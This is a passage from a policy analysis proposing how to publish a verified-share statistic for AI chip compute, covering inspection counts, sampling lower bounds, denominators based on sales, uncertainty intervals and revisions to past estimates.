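The "count checked" row is based on the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, and assumes they were as fast on average as the GPUs that Nvidia could not find. This figure is generous, because Nvidia was checking chips it had sold and its count left a large gap unexplained. The row would be zero if only inspections by a government or an international body counted. Either way, about 31 million H100e remain unaccounted for, though most of that compute is probably not hidden.

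The headline figure should use the same definition every quarter, counting compute in clusters where someone other than the owner has checked the number of chips in the past 12 months. A cluster would drop out of the numerator if nobody repeated the count, unless seals or cameras showed that no chips had left. The series should also list who did the checking and separately report the share of compute whose use has been checked, so that a government can't present one share as the other.

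The publisher needs a count of each chip model for the numerator. When inspectors check only a sample, the publisher should use the lower end of the range the sample supports. For example, if inspectors find all 300 chips in a random sample from a declared 100,000, the publisher should count 99,000. Owners who worry about revealing a site's capacity could let the publisher release only national or regional totals, though the total for a country with one large cluster would still reveal that cluster's capacity.

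The denominator should start as chips sold minus estimated retirements, and the publisher should also show the number of chips in operation. Once the verified share passes roughly 60%, subtracting from sales becomes too inaccurate, and the publisher should switch to a running account. Chipmakers would have to begin recording serial numbers and destinations well before then, because reconstructing the opening inventory gets harder every time chips change hands. For at least a year after the switch, the publisher should calculate the share both ways so that readers don't mistake the effect of the new method for a real change in the share.

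Each issue needs an interval for unaccounted compute in H100e as well as for the share. A fall in the share from 99% to 98% doubles the unaccounted compute even if the stock hasn't grown. The publisher should also state which errors each interval covers.

Revised estimates will sometimes change the share more than inspections do. Epoch AI's correction for Amazon's Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total. If inspectors had already verified 10 million H100e, lowering the total from 20.7 to 20 million would have raised the share from 48% to 50% with no new inspections. The publisher should therefore keep every past edition available, recalculate earlier quarters with the new data, and show how much of each change in the share came from new inspections, expired inspections, newly sold chips and revised estimates.
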